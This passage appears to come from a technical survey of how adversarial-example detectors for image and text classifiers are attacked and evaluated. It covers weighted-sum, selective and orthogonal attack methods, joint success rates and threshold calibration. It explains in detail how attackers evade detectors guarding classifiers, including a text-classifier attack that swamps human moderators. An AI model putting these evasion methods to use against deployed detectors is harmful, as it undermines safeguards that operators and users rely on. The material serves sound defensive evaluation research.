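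Chen and colleagues also propose a curve that does not require choosing a cost function in advance. For each α between 0 and 1, it gives the share of images for which either some change of up to αε causes a rejection or a wrong answer, or some change of up to ε causes a wrong answer. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's measure. At α = 1 every rejection counts as an error, as in the standard robust error for classifiers without a detector. One can use the curve to calculate the total loss for any cost function that decreases from 1 to 0.

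How rejections are scored can reverse a conclusion about a defence. CCAT trains a network to be less confident about attacked images, then rejects images with low confidence. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it had a robust accuracy of 75.50% by Tramèr's measure and rejected only 1.82% of clean images. Yet for 99.30% of test images, the attacker could make the system reject the image with a change of at most 0.02, one-twentieth of the budget.

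Chen and colleagues compared CCAT with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, combined with rejection of low-confidence images. They also tested their own method, CPR, which rejects an image if a small further change would alter its predicted label. These are the total robust losses on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, where lower is better:

| Cost of rejection | CCAT | TRADES with rejection | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
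| Only clean images (α₀ = 0) | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.039 |
| Changes up to 5% of the budget | 0.926 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| Changes up to 10% of the budget | 1.000 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.945 | 0.075 | 0.133 |

CCAT's loss rises from moderate to the maximum when rejecting inputs with small changes is penalised. CPR's loss barely changes under the step penalties, but it is higher than TRADES's under the ramp penalty because CPR tends to reject inputs with large changes, and the ramp still penalises those rejections.

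A simple case shows how CPR avoids rejecting small changes. Suppose every clean image is correctly classified and lies at least 0.75ε from the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. The system rejects any image within 0.25ε of that boundary. A change of less than 0.5ε leaves the image more than 0.25ε away, so the system still answers correctly. A larger change, up to ε, can carry the image at most 0.25ε past the boundary, where the system still rejects it, so the attacker can force a rejection but never a wrong answer.

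It is reasonable to assume that slightly changed images should be classified rather than rejected, partly because images also change without any attack. Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector to reject 5% of clean images, then tested it on images altered without an attack. It rejected 78.8% of pixelated images and 35.0% of images with added Gaussian noise. The rejection rate stayed near 5% for mild changes in brightness or contrast, and for random noise of up to 8/255 that did not change the classifier's prediction.

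When the system outputs ⊥, none of these measures, including Tramèr's definition and the total robust loss, depends on whether the classifier's withheld label was right. In the example above, attack C causes the detector to reject 200 images, 120 of which the classifier had labeled correctly. Counting those 120 as failures would lower the system's robust accuracy from 38% to 26%, and counting all 200 would lower it to 18%.

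An attacker can also aim to make the detector withhold correct answers. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack on text classifiers that succeeds when the detector flags the text, the classifier still labels it correctly, and the meaning stays the same for human readers. In the paper's setting, a human moderator checks every post that a website's detector flags. Each success wastes the moderator's time, and enough of them may persuade the company to stop using the detector.

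The attack adds words suggested by a language model next to the words that matter most to the classifier. Rusert tested it on four datasets with three detectors. Detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points on average, depending on the dataset and detector, while classifier accuracy generally stayed the same or rose. In one test on film reviews, a DistilBERT classifier labelled 98.9% of the altered reviews correctly, up from 92.0% before the attack. The detector, which checks whether replacing rare words lowers the classifier's confidence, flagged about 91% of them, compared with about 13% of the unaltered reviews.

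The joint success rate in that test cannot exceed 1.1%, because the classifier misclassified only 1.1% of the altered reviews. By that measure the system resisted the attack almost perfectly, but a moderator would have had to read nine out of ten reviews.

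## How requiring a label change affects the attack and its reported rate

An attacker who only has to get past the detector can submit an unaltered photograph. A detector set to a 5% false positive rate accepts 95% of clean images, so submitting images unaltered gives an evasion rate of about 95%. The joint success rate is zero if the classifier labelled those images correctly. In the invented example of a thousand images, Attack A's evasion rate of 95% was no better than leaving all the images unaltered.

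*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats the attacker's two goals as separate problems: making the classifier output a wrong class and making the detector output "benign", each within the same budget. The detector usually outputs "benign" for a clean image, and PGD usually makes an undefended classifier output a wrong class, so the difficulty is in achieving both with one image.

The verifier built by Vashagh and Razavi-Far shows how a label change can create that difficulty. It rejects an image when a second network gives little probability to the classifier's label. If the dog photograph keeps the label "dog", the second network normally agrees and the image passes. If the attacker changes the label to "ship", the image passes only if the second network also gives "ship" a substantial probability. The attacker then has to fool both networks, and the second is harder to fool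 because it was trained to recover the original label from attacked images.

### The weighted sum and its weight

Ordinary PGD has to keep the change within a budget and produce a wrong label. It treats the budget as a constraint, which it enforces by clipping every pixel value back into the allowed range after each step. No such operation can restore a wrong label, because the classifier is a complicated non-linear function of the pixels, so PGD makes the wrong label its objective. Bryniarski and colleagues explain that this arrangement no longer works once there is a detector. The label and the detector's verdict are both non-linear conditions, so making one the objective leaves the other as a constraint that clipping can't enforce.

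The usual way around this is to add the two together. For a target class t, the attacker looks for the x′ that

minimises L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)
subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The loss L(x′, t) falls as the classifier's output moves towards the target label t, g is the detector's score, and λ is the weight on that score. For an untargeted attack, −L(x′, y) replaces L(x′, t), where y is the true label. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes an early version that weights the classifier by 1 − σ and the detector by σ, where σ lies between 0 and 1. Setting σ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and setting σ = 1 removes the label requirement.

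λ has no natural value because its effect depends on the scale of the detector's scores. If a defender doubles every detector score and the threshold, the detector behaves exactly as before, but the attacker must halve λ to run the same attack. An attacker therefore can't assume that a weight that works well against one detector will work well against another.

An invented example shows how the sum can fail at every weight. Suppose the attacker has 10 units of change to divide between a "label" direction and a "detector" direction. The label becomes wrong once 6 units go in the label direction. The detector's score starts at −1, and the detector rejects anything above 0. Each unit in the label direction raises the score by 0.5, and each unit in the detector direction lowers it by 0.5. The attacker can succeed by putting 6 units in the label direction and 4 in the detector direction, which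 gives a wrong label and a score of exactly 0, which the detector accepts.

Suppose the attacker now minimises λ times the score, minus the units spent on the label. If λ is below 1, the total is lowest when all 10 units are spent on the label. This produces a wrong answer, but the score is 4, so the detector rejects it. If λ is above 1, the total is lowest when all 10 are spent on the detector. The score drops to −6, far below what is needed, but the label never changes. At λ = 1, every division of the 10 units gives the same total, so minimising it doesn't favour the one that works.

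Bryniarski and colleagues call this failure perturbation waste. An attack that must satisfy c₁(x′) ≤ 0 and c₂(x′) ≤ 0 has wasted perturbation budget when c₁ is well below zero while c₂ is still positive. For example, an image may have a detector score of −6 but still be labeled "dog". The reverse also happens, when the attacker keeps raising the classifier's confidence in "ship" on an image that the detector still rejects.

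Real losses are curved, so a suitable λ often exists, but the attacker doesn't know it in advance and may have to change it during the search. A weight that works at the end of the attack, when the label is already wrong, can be so large at the start that the image never leaves its original class.

An untargeted weighted sum is also more likely than a targeted one to keep using budget on a label that is already wrong. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a label. In an untargeted attack, pushing the true label's probability from 1% down to 0.01% doesn't change the prediction, but it raises the loss from 4.6 to 9.2. At λ = 1, the attacker would accept an increase of up to 4.6 in the detector's score for that useless gain. In a targeted attack, raising the target label's probability from 99% to 99.99% lowers the loss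 by only 0.01, so the classifier term has almost no effect after that point.

The terms themselves can also be badly chosen. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence with a separate detector for each class. The defence's designers had tested it with their own adaptive attack, which raised the scores of all the detectors and so used up a limited budget on scores the attacker did not need to raise.

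### Selective and orthogonal updates

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two ways of avoiding the sum. Selective updates work on one condition at a time. At each step the attacker checks the current label and follows

- the gradient of L(x′, t), if the classifier does not yet output t,
- the gradient of g(x′), if it does.

This attack needs no λ, and it takes no steps to evade the detector while the label is still correct. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had already alternated between the two losses in this way, while preventing its classifier steps from making the image easier to detect. It reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02, meaning that the detector almost always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

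In the invented example, selective updates first use 6 units on the label, which leaves the score at 2. The quickest way to lower the score is then to move one unit from the label direction to the detector direction. That makes the label correct again, so the next step adds a unit back to the label direction. After four such rounds the attacker reaches 6 and 4, the solution that the weighted sum could not rank above the others. One more detector step would turn the label back to "dog", so the attacker has to save the successful image when it appears instead of keeping the last one.

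The example also shows how selective updates can go wrong. Each detector step undid part of the previous classifier step. If the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step cancels almost all of the one before, and the image moves back and forth across the boundary with little net progress.

Orthogonal updates are meant to prevent this. The attacker still chooses which condition to work on by checking the label, but first removes from the chosen gradient whatever part would affect the other condition. When the label is still correct, the step direction is

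∇L − ( (∇L · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖² ) ∇g

and when the label is already the target, L and g swap places. This is the same subtraction that Balasubramanian and colleagues used to walk from a goose to a terrier at constant confidence. A small step in the resulting direction improves one condition and leaves the other almost unchanged.

Orthogonal updates also have weaknesses. The guarantee covers only very small steps, and clipping the image back into its budget can bring the conflict back. If the gradients are exactly opposed, the subtraction leaves no update at all. Orthogonal updates can also satisfy a condition by a wider margin than necessary. In the example, the direction that leaves the score unchanged puts equal amounts into both directions. The attacker runs out of budget at 5 and 5, with the score still at its original −1 and the label still correct. The detector would not have flagged a score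 of 0, but the method never used that margin. With 12 units it would have succeeded at 6 and 6.

### Four detectors attacked again in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues used these methods on four published detectors. One was the honeypot defence, which *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* had already shown to be vulnerable. Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second classifier on the network's internal activity. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the network's output with that of a second network, which is given a transformed version of the image. The last detector uses SPAM features, which are statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels. These features come from research on finding hidden messages in pictures.

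The table gives joint success rates for targeted attacks at ε = 0.01, a little under a third of the usual 8/255, with each detector set to a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | First published | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DLA | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| SID | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| SPAM features | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

At a budget of about 8/255, the best attack on each detector succeeded every time. The honeypot and DLA teams confirmed that the attacked images they received evaded detection. The evidence for the SPAM features is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of the original ensemble of classifiers. The 98.8% result therefore shows that the features can be evaded, but it does not establish that the exact published detector can be.

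If Bryniarski and colleagues had tried only orthogonal updates, they would have reported that DLA stopped 63% of attacks. With selective updates and the same budget, DLA stopped only 17%. The tight budget may be one reason for the gap, because orthogonal updates also failed only under a tight budget in the invented example, and both methods reached 100% success on DLA at the larger budget. On SID, the orthogonal attack did better. The two methods were nearly level at a 5% false positive rate, but at 50% the orthogonal attack succeeded 76.6% of the time and the selective one 49.1%.

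A low success rate is therefore a lower limit on what attackers can do. A search may rarely find an image that meets both conditions because such images are rare or because the search wastes its budget. For these four detectors, the main reason was the wasted budget.

Researchers can also come to accept a lower limit on an attack's success rate as the defence's actual failure rate. Yun and colleagues compare their own detector with earlier ones and list DLA's system robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 as 62.60%, which is 100% minus the orthogonal attack's 37.4% success rate. The selective attack from the same 2021 study would have given 17%.

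*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports low rates of this kind. One of its attacks avoids the weighted sum by treating the classifier and detector as a single classifier with an extra class, "detected". It started from 1,700 images that had fooled the classifier but not the detector, and turned 16.5% of them into images that fooled both. A second attack, on a differently trained network, had a 14% success rate. The detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that provides no useful gradient, and an attack built for random forests would probably do better, according to the paper.

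### Opposed gradients in a newer detector

Yun and colleagues directly measured how much the two conditions conflict. Their detector combines two scores. The recovery score is high when the network's inner layers cannot be reconstructed from its last inner layer the way they can be for clean images. The output score is high when slight transformations of the image change the prediction a lot relative to how much they change the inner layers.

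They compared gradients by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. On 1,000 images that PGD had pushed into a wrong class, the direction that strengthens the misclassification and the direction that lowers the recovery score had a median cosine of −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. On clean images the median was −0.031. For comparison, two random directions among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

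An attacker starting from a clean image thus meets little conflict at first, but strong conflict after the label has changed. This fits the argument that one λ may not suit the whole search. Strong conflict also slows an attack that uses orthogonal updates. At a cosine of −0.762, removing the conflicting part of the gradient leaves about 65% of its length, so the attacker can still make progress, but more slowly.

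Only one of the two scores conflicts with misclassification. For the other, the output score, the median cosine between its gradient and the misclassification gradient was 0.088 on the same images, which is close to neutral. These measurements come from images produced by attacks on the classifier alone, and the gradients could differ during an attack that accounts for the detector from the start.

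Yun and colleagues then attacked the whole system on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The weighted-sum attack replaced a part of the detector that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing its steps. System robust accuracy, one minus the joint success rate, was as follows:

| Attack | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Query attack that ignores the detector | 97.62% | 97.85% |
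| Orthogonal updates | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | 23.39% | 74.83% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.50 | 22.64% | 73.00% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1.00 | 20.72% | 68.53% |

Here the older weighted-sum attack got a wrong answer past the detector on 77% to 79% of images at the 5% setting, compared with 66% for orthogonal updates. Part of the gap may come from the label requirement. The weighted-sum attack accepted any wrong label. The orthogonal attack used settings from earlier evaluations, including that of Bryniarski and colleagues, whose attacks all had to reach a chosen class.

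The most effective weight was the largest one tried, so a larger one might have done more damage. At 5% false positives, the three weights are too close to rank, because repeated runs at λ = 1 varied by about eight points. The order is clearer at 50%, and is what one would expect if an untargeted sum tends to overemphasize the label. The *TriScore* results described earlier also depended heavily on the choice of weight. An attacker can try several weights and both kinds of update, and keep whichever works.

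The attacker also needs to target the score that the defender uses. When the defence used only the output score, at a 50% false positive rate, system robust accuracy was 46% if the attack targeted that score and 64% if it targeted the recovery score. Combining the two scores in the defence made the attacker's search harder, as expected from an extra condition. Under orthogonal updates at the 5% setting, robust accuracy was about 17% with either score alone and 33.70% with both.

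The budget can change which detector looks better. Under orthogonal updates at the 5% setting, the earlier detector BEYOND kept 88.38% at ε = 0.01, compared with 75.40% for the newer detector. At ε = 8/255, BEYOND fell to 13.80%, while the newer detector kept 33.70%.

The paper's results look far more favourable with an adversarially trained classifier in place of the ordinary one. System robust accuracy was then at least 93.32% for all three weights at 5% false positives. The similar combinations described earlier reached at most 83.08%, but the classifiers may differ, so the figures do not contradict each other. The corresponding joint success rate, below 7%, could mean that the detector caught most of the wrong labels, or that the attack used its budget to evade the detector and left most labels correct. The joint rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

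### Other evaluations from 2026

Several recent evaluations use a weighted sum with fixed weights for the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* sets both weights to 1 in every experiment. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 9%, so they did change labels, but the detector still separated attacked from clean images with an average AUC of 0.877.

The results for each attack raise a doubt about that figure. The AUC was 0.836 for an attack that takes one large step, 0.874 for PGD with 20 steps, and 0.912 for a more elaborate attack with 100 steps. If the longer attacks had used their extra steps to evade the detector, the AUC should have fallen. They may instead have used those steps to increase the classifier's error on images it already mislabeled, which an untargeted sum encourages. Or the one-step attack may have left more labels correct, and images with correct labels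 may have looked more like clean ones to the detector. Trying several weights and reporting the joint success rate for each attack would help decide between these explanations.

*USAD* (2026) describes a detector that judges a set of images together. Its adaptive attack maximises the classifier's total loss over the N images minus the detection statistic for the set, with no adjustable weight λ between the two terms. Their relative importance can still depend on how many images the attacker submits, because the classifier term is a sum of N losses and the detector term is a single number.

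In the tests of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, between 96.4% and almost 100% of attacks reached their target class. The 57% bypass rate on CIFAR-10 counts only those attacks, but since nearly all attacks reached their target, the joint success rate must be between 55% and 57%. An attack that nearly always reaches its target class but passes the verifier only about half the time may be putting too much weight on the label. More weight on the verifier could raise the joint rate, or it could just make fewer attacks reach their target class. Training against combined attacks clearly made a difference, however, because the share getting past the verifier rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in a test without that training.

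Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, test a different kind of detector, which examines how strongly an image matches a fixed list of text descriptions. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was about 99% against attacks designed without regard to the detector. Under a separate protocol with attacks designed to account for it, the AUC was 82.4% for PGD, 78.6% for a Carlini-Wagner attack and 76.9% for an attack that slightly warps the image. The detector outperformed four simpler ones under the same protocol. Because these figures are AUCs, and attacks that failed to change the label could also affect them, they cannot be converted into joint success rates.

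### Any wrong label, a chosen label or a confident one

A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label, so its success rate should be lower than an untargeted attack's. Suppose there are ten classes, the attacker picks one of the nine wrong ones at random for each image, and the search finds a solution whenever one exists. If the targeted success rate is q, the untargeted rate is at least q, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The untargeted rate is at most 9q, reached when each vulnerable image can be pushed into only one wrong class, so a targeted rate of 2% allows an untargeted rate of up to 18%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a targeted rate of 2% gives no useful upper limit, because 999 times 2% exceeds 100%.

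Bryniarski and colleagues call untargeted attacks about an order of magnitude easier than targeted ones, but they ran only targeted attacks, reasoning that if the harder attack succeeds, the easier one will too. A successful targeted attack is therefore enough to show that a detector is broken, but a failed one doesn't show that the detector is robust, because it may still let through many wrong labels other than the target.

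In Qin and colleagues' MNIST tests, dropping the chosen target raised the detector-aware attack's joint success rate by about 20 percentage points against the convolutional network that redraws images from the predicted class alone, but lowered it by 0.7 points against the network that uses all the features. A perfect untargeted search would do at least as well as a targeted one, so the small drop reflects the limits of the search.

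Some attackers want the wrong label to come with high confidence, for instance because the system ignores uncertain predictions. A common way to ask for this is the Carlini-Wagner loss. Let z_j be the classifier's raw score for class j, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is

max( 0, max_{j≠t} z_j − z_t + κ )

When κ = 0, the loss term reaches zero as soon as the target class has the highest score. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads the next class by κ. A lead of 10 makes the target about 22,000 times as probable as the next class.

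Attacking an ordinary classifier may be barely harder when the attack must both change the label and pass a detector. One of the simple detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked rejects an image when the classifier's highest probability is too low, so a misclassified image passes if the classifier is confident enough in the wrong label. Of the attacks that reached their target class, 99.4% passed this detector on CIFAR-10, 97.2% on SVHN and 99.9% on STL-10. Raising the target class's probability helps an attack meet both conditions.

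High confidence alone does not reliably get an attack past a confidence-based detector, even when the attack does not take the detector into account. In the vision-language experiments of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, such a detector had AUCs of 66% to 73% against Carlini-Wagner attacks with κ = 10 on CIFAR-10, and 90% to 94% against PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, its AUC against the same Carlini-Wagner attacks was at least 98.8%. Carlini-Wagner attacks are also designed to keep the change to the image small, so κ may not be the cause of the difference from PGD.

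Other detectors catch confident attacks because the attacks are unusual in some other way. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, studied a test that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the class scores drift back towards another class. They ran targeted attacks with κ = 50 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. More than 99% fooled the classifier, but at a 5% false positive rate the test caught over 98% of them at three of the four noise levels and 55.4% at the lowest.

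They then changed the attack's objective. For each class, they averaged the raw scores of clean images, with and without noise, and pushed each attacked image's scores towards the averages for its target class. The aim was now a typical-looking wrong answer rather than the most confident one. The attack still fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time, and the test caught at most 2.2%. The comparison shows that a more extreme wrong label can be worse for the attacker, but it does not isolate the effect of confidence because they did not vary κ.

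Hosseini and colleagues also trained a new detector on these typical-looking attacks, and it caught 62.7% of them. When the attack used a weighted sum that included the new detector's loss, with fixed weights of 0.25 on the classifier term and 0.75 on the detector term, the detector caught only 1.7%, and every image still fooled the classifier. After 25 rounds of retraining against such attacks, the detector still caught only 2.9%. A plain weighted sum was enough to fool the classifier and evade this detector on nearly every image.

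## Which inputs are counted, at what threshold and over which attacks

An attacker submits 1,000 images to a classifier guarded by a detector. The classifier labelled 940 of the originals correctly. The attacker alters those 940 and makes the classifier mislabel 700 of them, and the detector accepts 560 of the 700. The other 60 images had wrong labels from the start, so the attacker leaves them as they are, and the detector accepts 57 of them. These invented counts support five success rates:

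| Success rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 76.0% | (700 + 60) / 1,000 | How often does the classifier mislabel a submitted image? |
| 74.5% | 700 / 940 | How often does the attack turn a correct label into a wrong one? |
| 61.7% | (560 + 57) / 1,000 | How often does the whole system give a wrong answer? |
| 59.6% | 560 / 940 | How often does the attack turn a correct label into a wrong answer that the detector accepts? |
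| 80.0% | 560 / 700 | When the attack has fooled the classifier, how often does the detector miss it? |

An operator who wants to know how many wrong answers reach users needs the 61.7% figure. For comparing attacks, 74.5% or 59.6% is more useful, because neither counts the 60 errors that existed before the attack as successes.

Here the choice of denominator changes the misclassification rate by only 1.5 points, but the gap can be much larger. If a classifier has clean accuracy a and the attack flips a share s of the correct labels, the misclassification rate over all images exceeds s by (1 − a)(1 − s). With a clean accuracy of 76%, an attack that flips 10% of the correct labels gives a rate of 31.6% over all images. The gap is largest for inaccurate classifiers and weak attacks.

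A measure's name does not always show which inputs are in the denominator. In the HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide for software that tests models under attack, "robust" performance covers all samples, while "adversarial" performance covers only those the model originally classified correctly. In the guide's example, robust accuracy is 24.0% and adversarial accuracy is 25.5%. Yun and colleagues, in their attack tests, use "robust accuracy" for accuracy on only the samples the model originally classified correctly.

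A detector adds another possible denominator. If it rejects 5% of clean images, it would reject about 47 of the 940 correctly labelled originals, leaving 893 that the system answered correctly before the attack. The attack turned between 513 and 560 of those correct answers into accepted wrong ones, a success rate of 57.4% to 62.7%, depending on how many of the 47 rejected originals are among the attacker's successes.

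### The reference label

An untargeted attack also needs a reference label to move the prediction away from. This should be the true label. Using the classifier's prediction for the original image instead requires no labelled data, and it makes no difference when that prediction is correct. But moving away from a wrong prediction may correct the mistake, as in the earlier case where an alteration changed a dog's label from "cat" to "dog".

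In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) found an error in the evaluation of a defence by Sen and colleagues that combines several networks of different numerical precision. The attack worked properly, but the evaluation gave it the predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it caused the classifier to label correctly some images it had previously got wrong. With the true labels, the defence's robust accuracy fell drastically. Zimmermann and colleagues reported a fall of at least 12% for each of the thirteen defences they re-examined, including this one.

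The choice of reference label can affect only images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, because for all others its original prediction matches the true label. If the 12% means percentage points and nothing else about the attack changed, the classifier must have mislabelled at least 12% of clean images. The same error would hardly matter for a classifier that is nearly always right.

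Scoring against the predicted labels can also hide the error. Suppose the attacker in the example does alter the 60 mislabelled images, using the predicted labels, and changes all 60 predictions, 25 of them to the correct class. The misclassification rate measured against the true labels falls from 76.0% to 73.5%. But an evaluation that scores against the predicted labels counts all 60 changes as successes and still reports 76.0%. A test that Zimmermann and colleagues designed to expose weak attacks also did not reveal the error, because it runs the attack on a substitute classifier that labels every starting image correctly, so the predicted and true labels never differ.

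### Failed attacks in a detector's AUC

The AUC compares attacked images with clean ones, so an evaluator has to decide whether an altered image that failed to change the label belongs among the attacked images. If a share w of the attacks succeeded, the AUC with failures included is

AUC = w · AUC(successes) + (1 − w) · AUC(failures)

where each term compares that group with the same clean images. Suppose half the attacks fail, the detector separates successes from clean images with an AUC of 0.95, and the failures look almost clean, with an AUC of 0.55. The combined AUC is 0.75. An attack that spends most of its budget on the detector can distort the figure further. If 80% of its images keep the right label and have an AUC of 0.10, while the successes have 0.90, the combined AUC is 0.26. The detector seems to have collapsed, yet it still separates most of the harmful images from clean ones.

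Discarding the failures removes this distortion but hides how often the attack works. If an attack fools the classifier on only ten images in a thousand, the detector's AUC is based on those ten, and the attack looks as dangerous as one that fools the classifier every time and has the same AUC. Attacks are also compared on different sets of images, because each is scored only on the images where it succeeded.

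Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, combine this filtering with a worst case over several attacks. They group attacks by distance measure and budget, then apply the following rule to each group:

1. Attack every clean image with every attack in the group.
2. Discard each altered image that does not fool the classifier.
3. Count an original as detected if the detector flags all of its remaining variants, and as missed if it accepts at least one.
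4. Count a clean image as a false positive if the detector flags it.

Originals with no successful variant are excluded. For the rest, only successful variants determine whether the original counts as detected. The accompanying text and a later example make this clear, although the printed formula could be read as requiring every attack to have succeeded. The AUC compares clean images with each remaining original's least suspicious successful variant.

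The attacks differ mainly in the loss they maximise, and Granese and colleagues use four losses. The first is cross-entropy. The next two, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance, measure how far the predicted probabilities have moved from those for the original image. The fourth, Gini impurity, is highest when the classifier is most uncertain, so maximising it tends to leave images near the boundary between classes.

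The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each of five detectors rejects when set to catch 95% of attacks. Each figure is an average over attack budgets measured in L1 distance, the sum of all pixel changes. Lower is better, and random guessing would give 95%.

| Detector | Cross-entropy alone | Gini alone | MEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS (image statistics) | 75.7% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
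| KD-BU (feature density and uncertainty) | 88.6% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| LID (local dimensionality of features) | 82.1% | 49.9% | 95.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 25.1% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| MagNet (reconstruction error) | 93.5% | 93.2% | 93.7% |

The other two losses gave results within two points of cross-entropy for every detector. Feature squeezing therefore looks good against three of the four losses, and the Gini attack accounts for almost all of its decline. Its AUC follows the same pattern, at 92.8% for cross-entropy, 73.5% for Gini and 75.4% under MEAD. LID does worse under MEAD than against any single loss, which suggests that different attacks evade it on different images. Averaged over the groups with a distance limit, the AUCs under MEAD ranged from 53.0% to 71.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.5% to 93.4% on MNIST.

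For feature squeezing, the MEAD result, which is meant to be the worst case, is slightly better than the result for Gini attacks alone. Granese and colleagues attribute such cases to discarding attacks that fail to fool the classifier. Suppose cross-entropy attacks fool the classifier on ten images and the detector flags all ten, while Gini attacks fool it on only four of the ten and the detector misses two. The detection rate is 100% for cross-entropy and 50% for Gini. Under MEAD, all ten originals count because at least one attack succeeded on each, and the detector misses two, so the rate is 80%.

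A fixed denominator avoids this. Suppose an image counts as a success if any attack both fools the classifier and escapes the detector, and the total is divided by all ten images. The joint success rate is then 0% for cross-entropy, 20% for Gini and 20% for the worst case. The worst-case rate can never be lower than the rate for any attack it includes.

MEAD's results also depend on how many attacks are in each group. If a detector catches 90% of each of four attacks independently, it catches all four on only 66% of images. The L1 groups contain only PGD with different losses, while some L∞ groups pool PGD with three other methods. The lower detection rates under L∞ therefore partly reflect the larger pool. The L∞ budgets go up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey, so some of the images at that budget may no longer be valid attacks. However,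 none of the attackers knew about the detector, so even the worst case over these attacks is an optimistic estimate of the detector's security.

### The strongest published attack

An evaluator with results from several attacks on a detector should report at least the most successful one. The comparison table in Yun and colleagues' paper does not do this for DLA, the detector that reads a network's internal activity. The table lists DLA's robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 as 62.60%, which matches the result of the weaker of two attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues. The stronger attack leaves 17%. At a 50% false positive rate, the table lists 83.70%, again from the weaker attack, while the stronger one leaves 55.9%.

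The figures had appeared earlier in a table in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the BEYOND detector. He, Yang and colleagues explain that the attack, which they call Orthogonal-PGD, has an orthogonal and a selective strategy, and that their comparison covers the orthogonal one, with the selective results in an appendix. Yun and colleagues label their table only "Orthogonal-PGD", so a reader cannot tell from it that the selective strategy was far more effective against DLA. The orthogonal strategy was stronger against the honeypot defence and SID, so the column does give the worse result for those two.

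Using one attack for every detector subjects them all to the same procedure, but it measures only how well each detector resists that procedure, and an attacker can choose another. The correction also has to apply to every row. Yun and colleagues' own detector keeps 33.70% at 8/255 in this table but about 21% under the weighted-sum attack they report separately, so replacing only DLA's figure with a worse one would favour the newer detectors.

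An attacker can run both attacks on every image and keep whichever result works, so 17% is only an upper limit on DLA's robust accuracy against the pair. The share of images on which at least one attack succeeds is between 83%, if the orthogonal attack adds nothing, and 100%, which is possible because the two success rates, 83% and 37.4%, sum to more than 100%. Robust accuracy is therefore between 0% and 17%, and only image-by-image results would narrow this range.

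The same reasoning applies to the settings of a single attack. He and colleagues tried six weights for one part of their adaptive attack on BEYOND. On CIFAR-100, the detector's AUC ranged from 88.49% to 94.37%, and they used the weight with the lowest AUC in their later tests. If they had used only the highest weight, the reported AUC would have been about six points higher.

### Setting the threshold

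A joint success rate "at 5% false positives" assumes that the threshold really rejects 5% of clean images. The evaluator estimates that threshold from a sample. Yun and colleagues sort the scores of n clean calibration images from lowest to highest and use the k-th score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the intended false positive rate. The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 images and α = 5%, k is 96, so the threshold is the 96th score. If new clean images come from the same source as the calibration images, the expected false positive rate is at most α. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, and the threshold from one particular sample can still be too low or too high.

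The formula also sets a minimum sample size. If k exceeds n, no score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the detector must accept everything. Nineteen clean images are enough for a 5% rate, but a 0.1% rate needs at least 999.

Yun and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 others for testing. The detector rejected 279 of the test images, or 5.58% instead of the intended 5%. The 95% interval, 4.98% to 6.25%, just includes 5%. It reflects only the sampling of the test images, and the calibration images add an error of about the same size. With both errors included, a deviation this large should occur by chance in roughly one experiment in five or six, so it gives little reason to doubt the rule.

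Smaller calibration sets produce much larger errors in the false positive rate. When Yun and colleagues drew repeated subsets, the rate varied by 2.00 percentage points with 100 images and by 0.25 points with 2,500. The 0.25-point figure is probably too low for fresh data, because large subsets drawn from the same pool overlap. The usual formula, √(α(1 − α)/n), gives about 0.44 points for 2,500 new images.

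These errors affect the attack's measured success rate. Against the weighted-sum attack at 8/255, increasing the false positive rate from 5% to 10% raised system robust accuracy from 20.72% to 25.96% when the attacker put the largest weight on the detector, and from 23.39% to 32.92% with the smallest weight. Each additional point of false positives added between one and two points of robust accuracy. A threshold based on 100 images could easily shift the result by two to four points, enough to reverse a close comparison between detectors.

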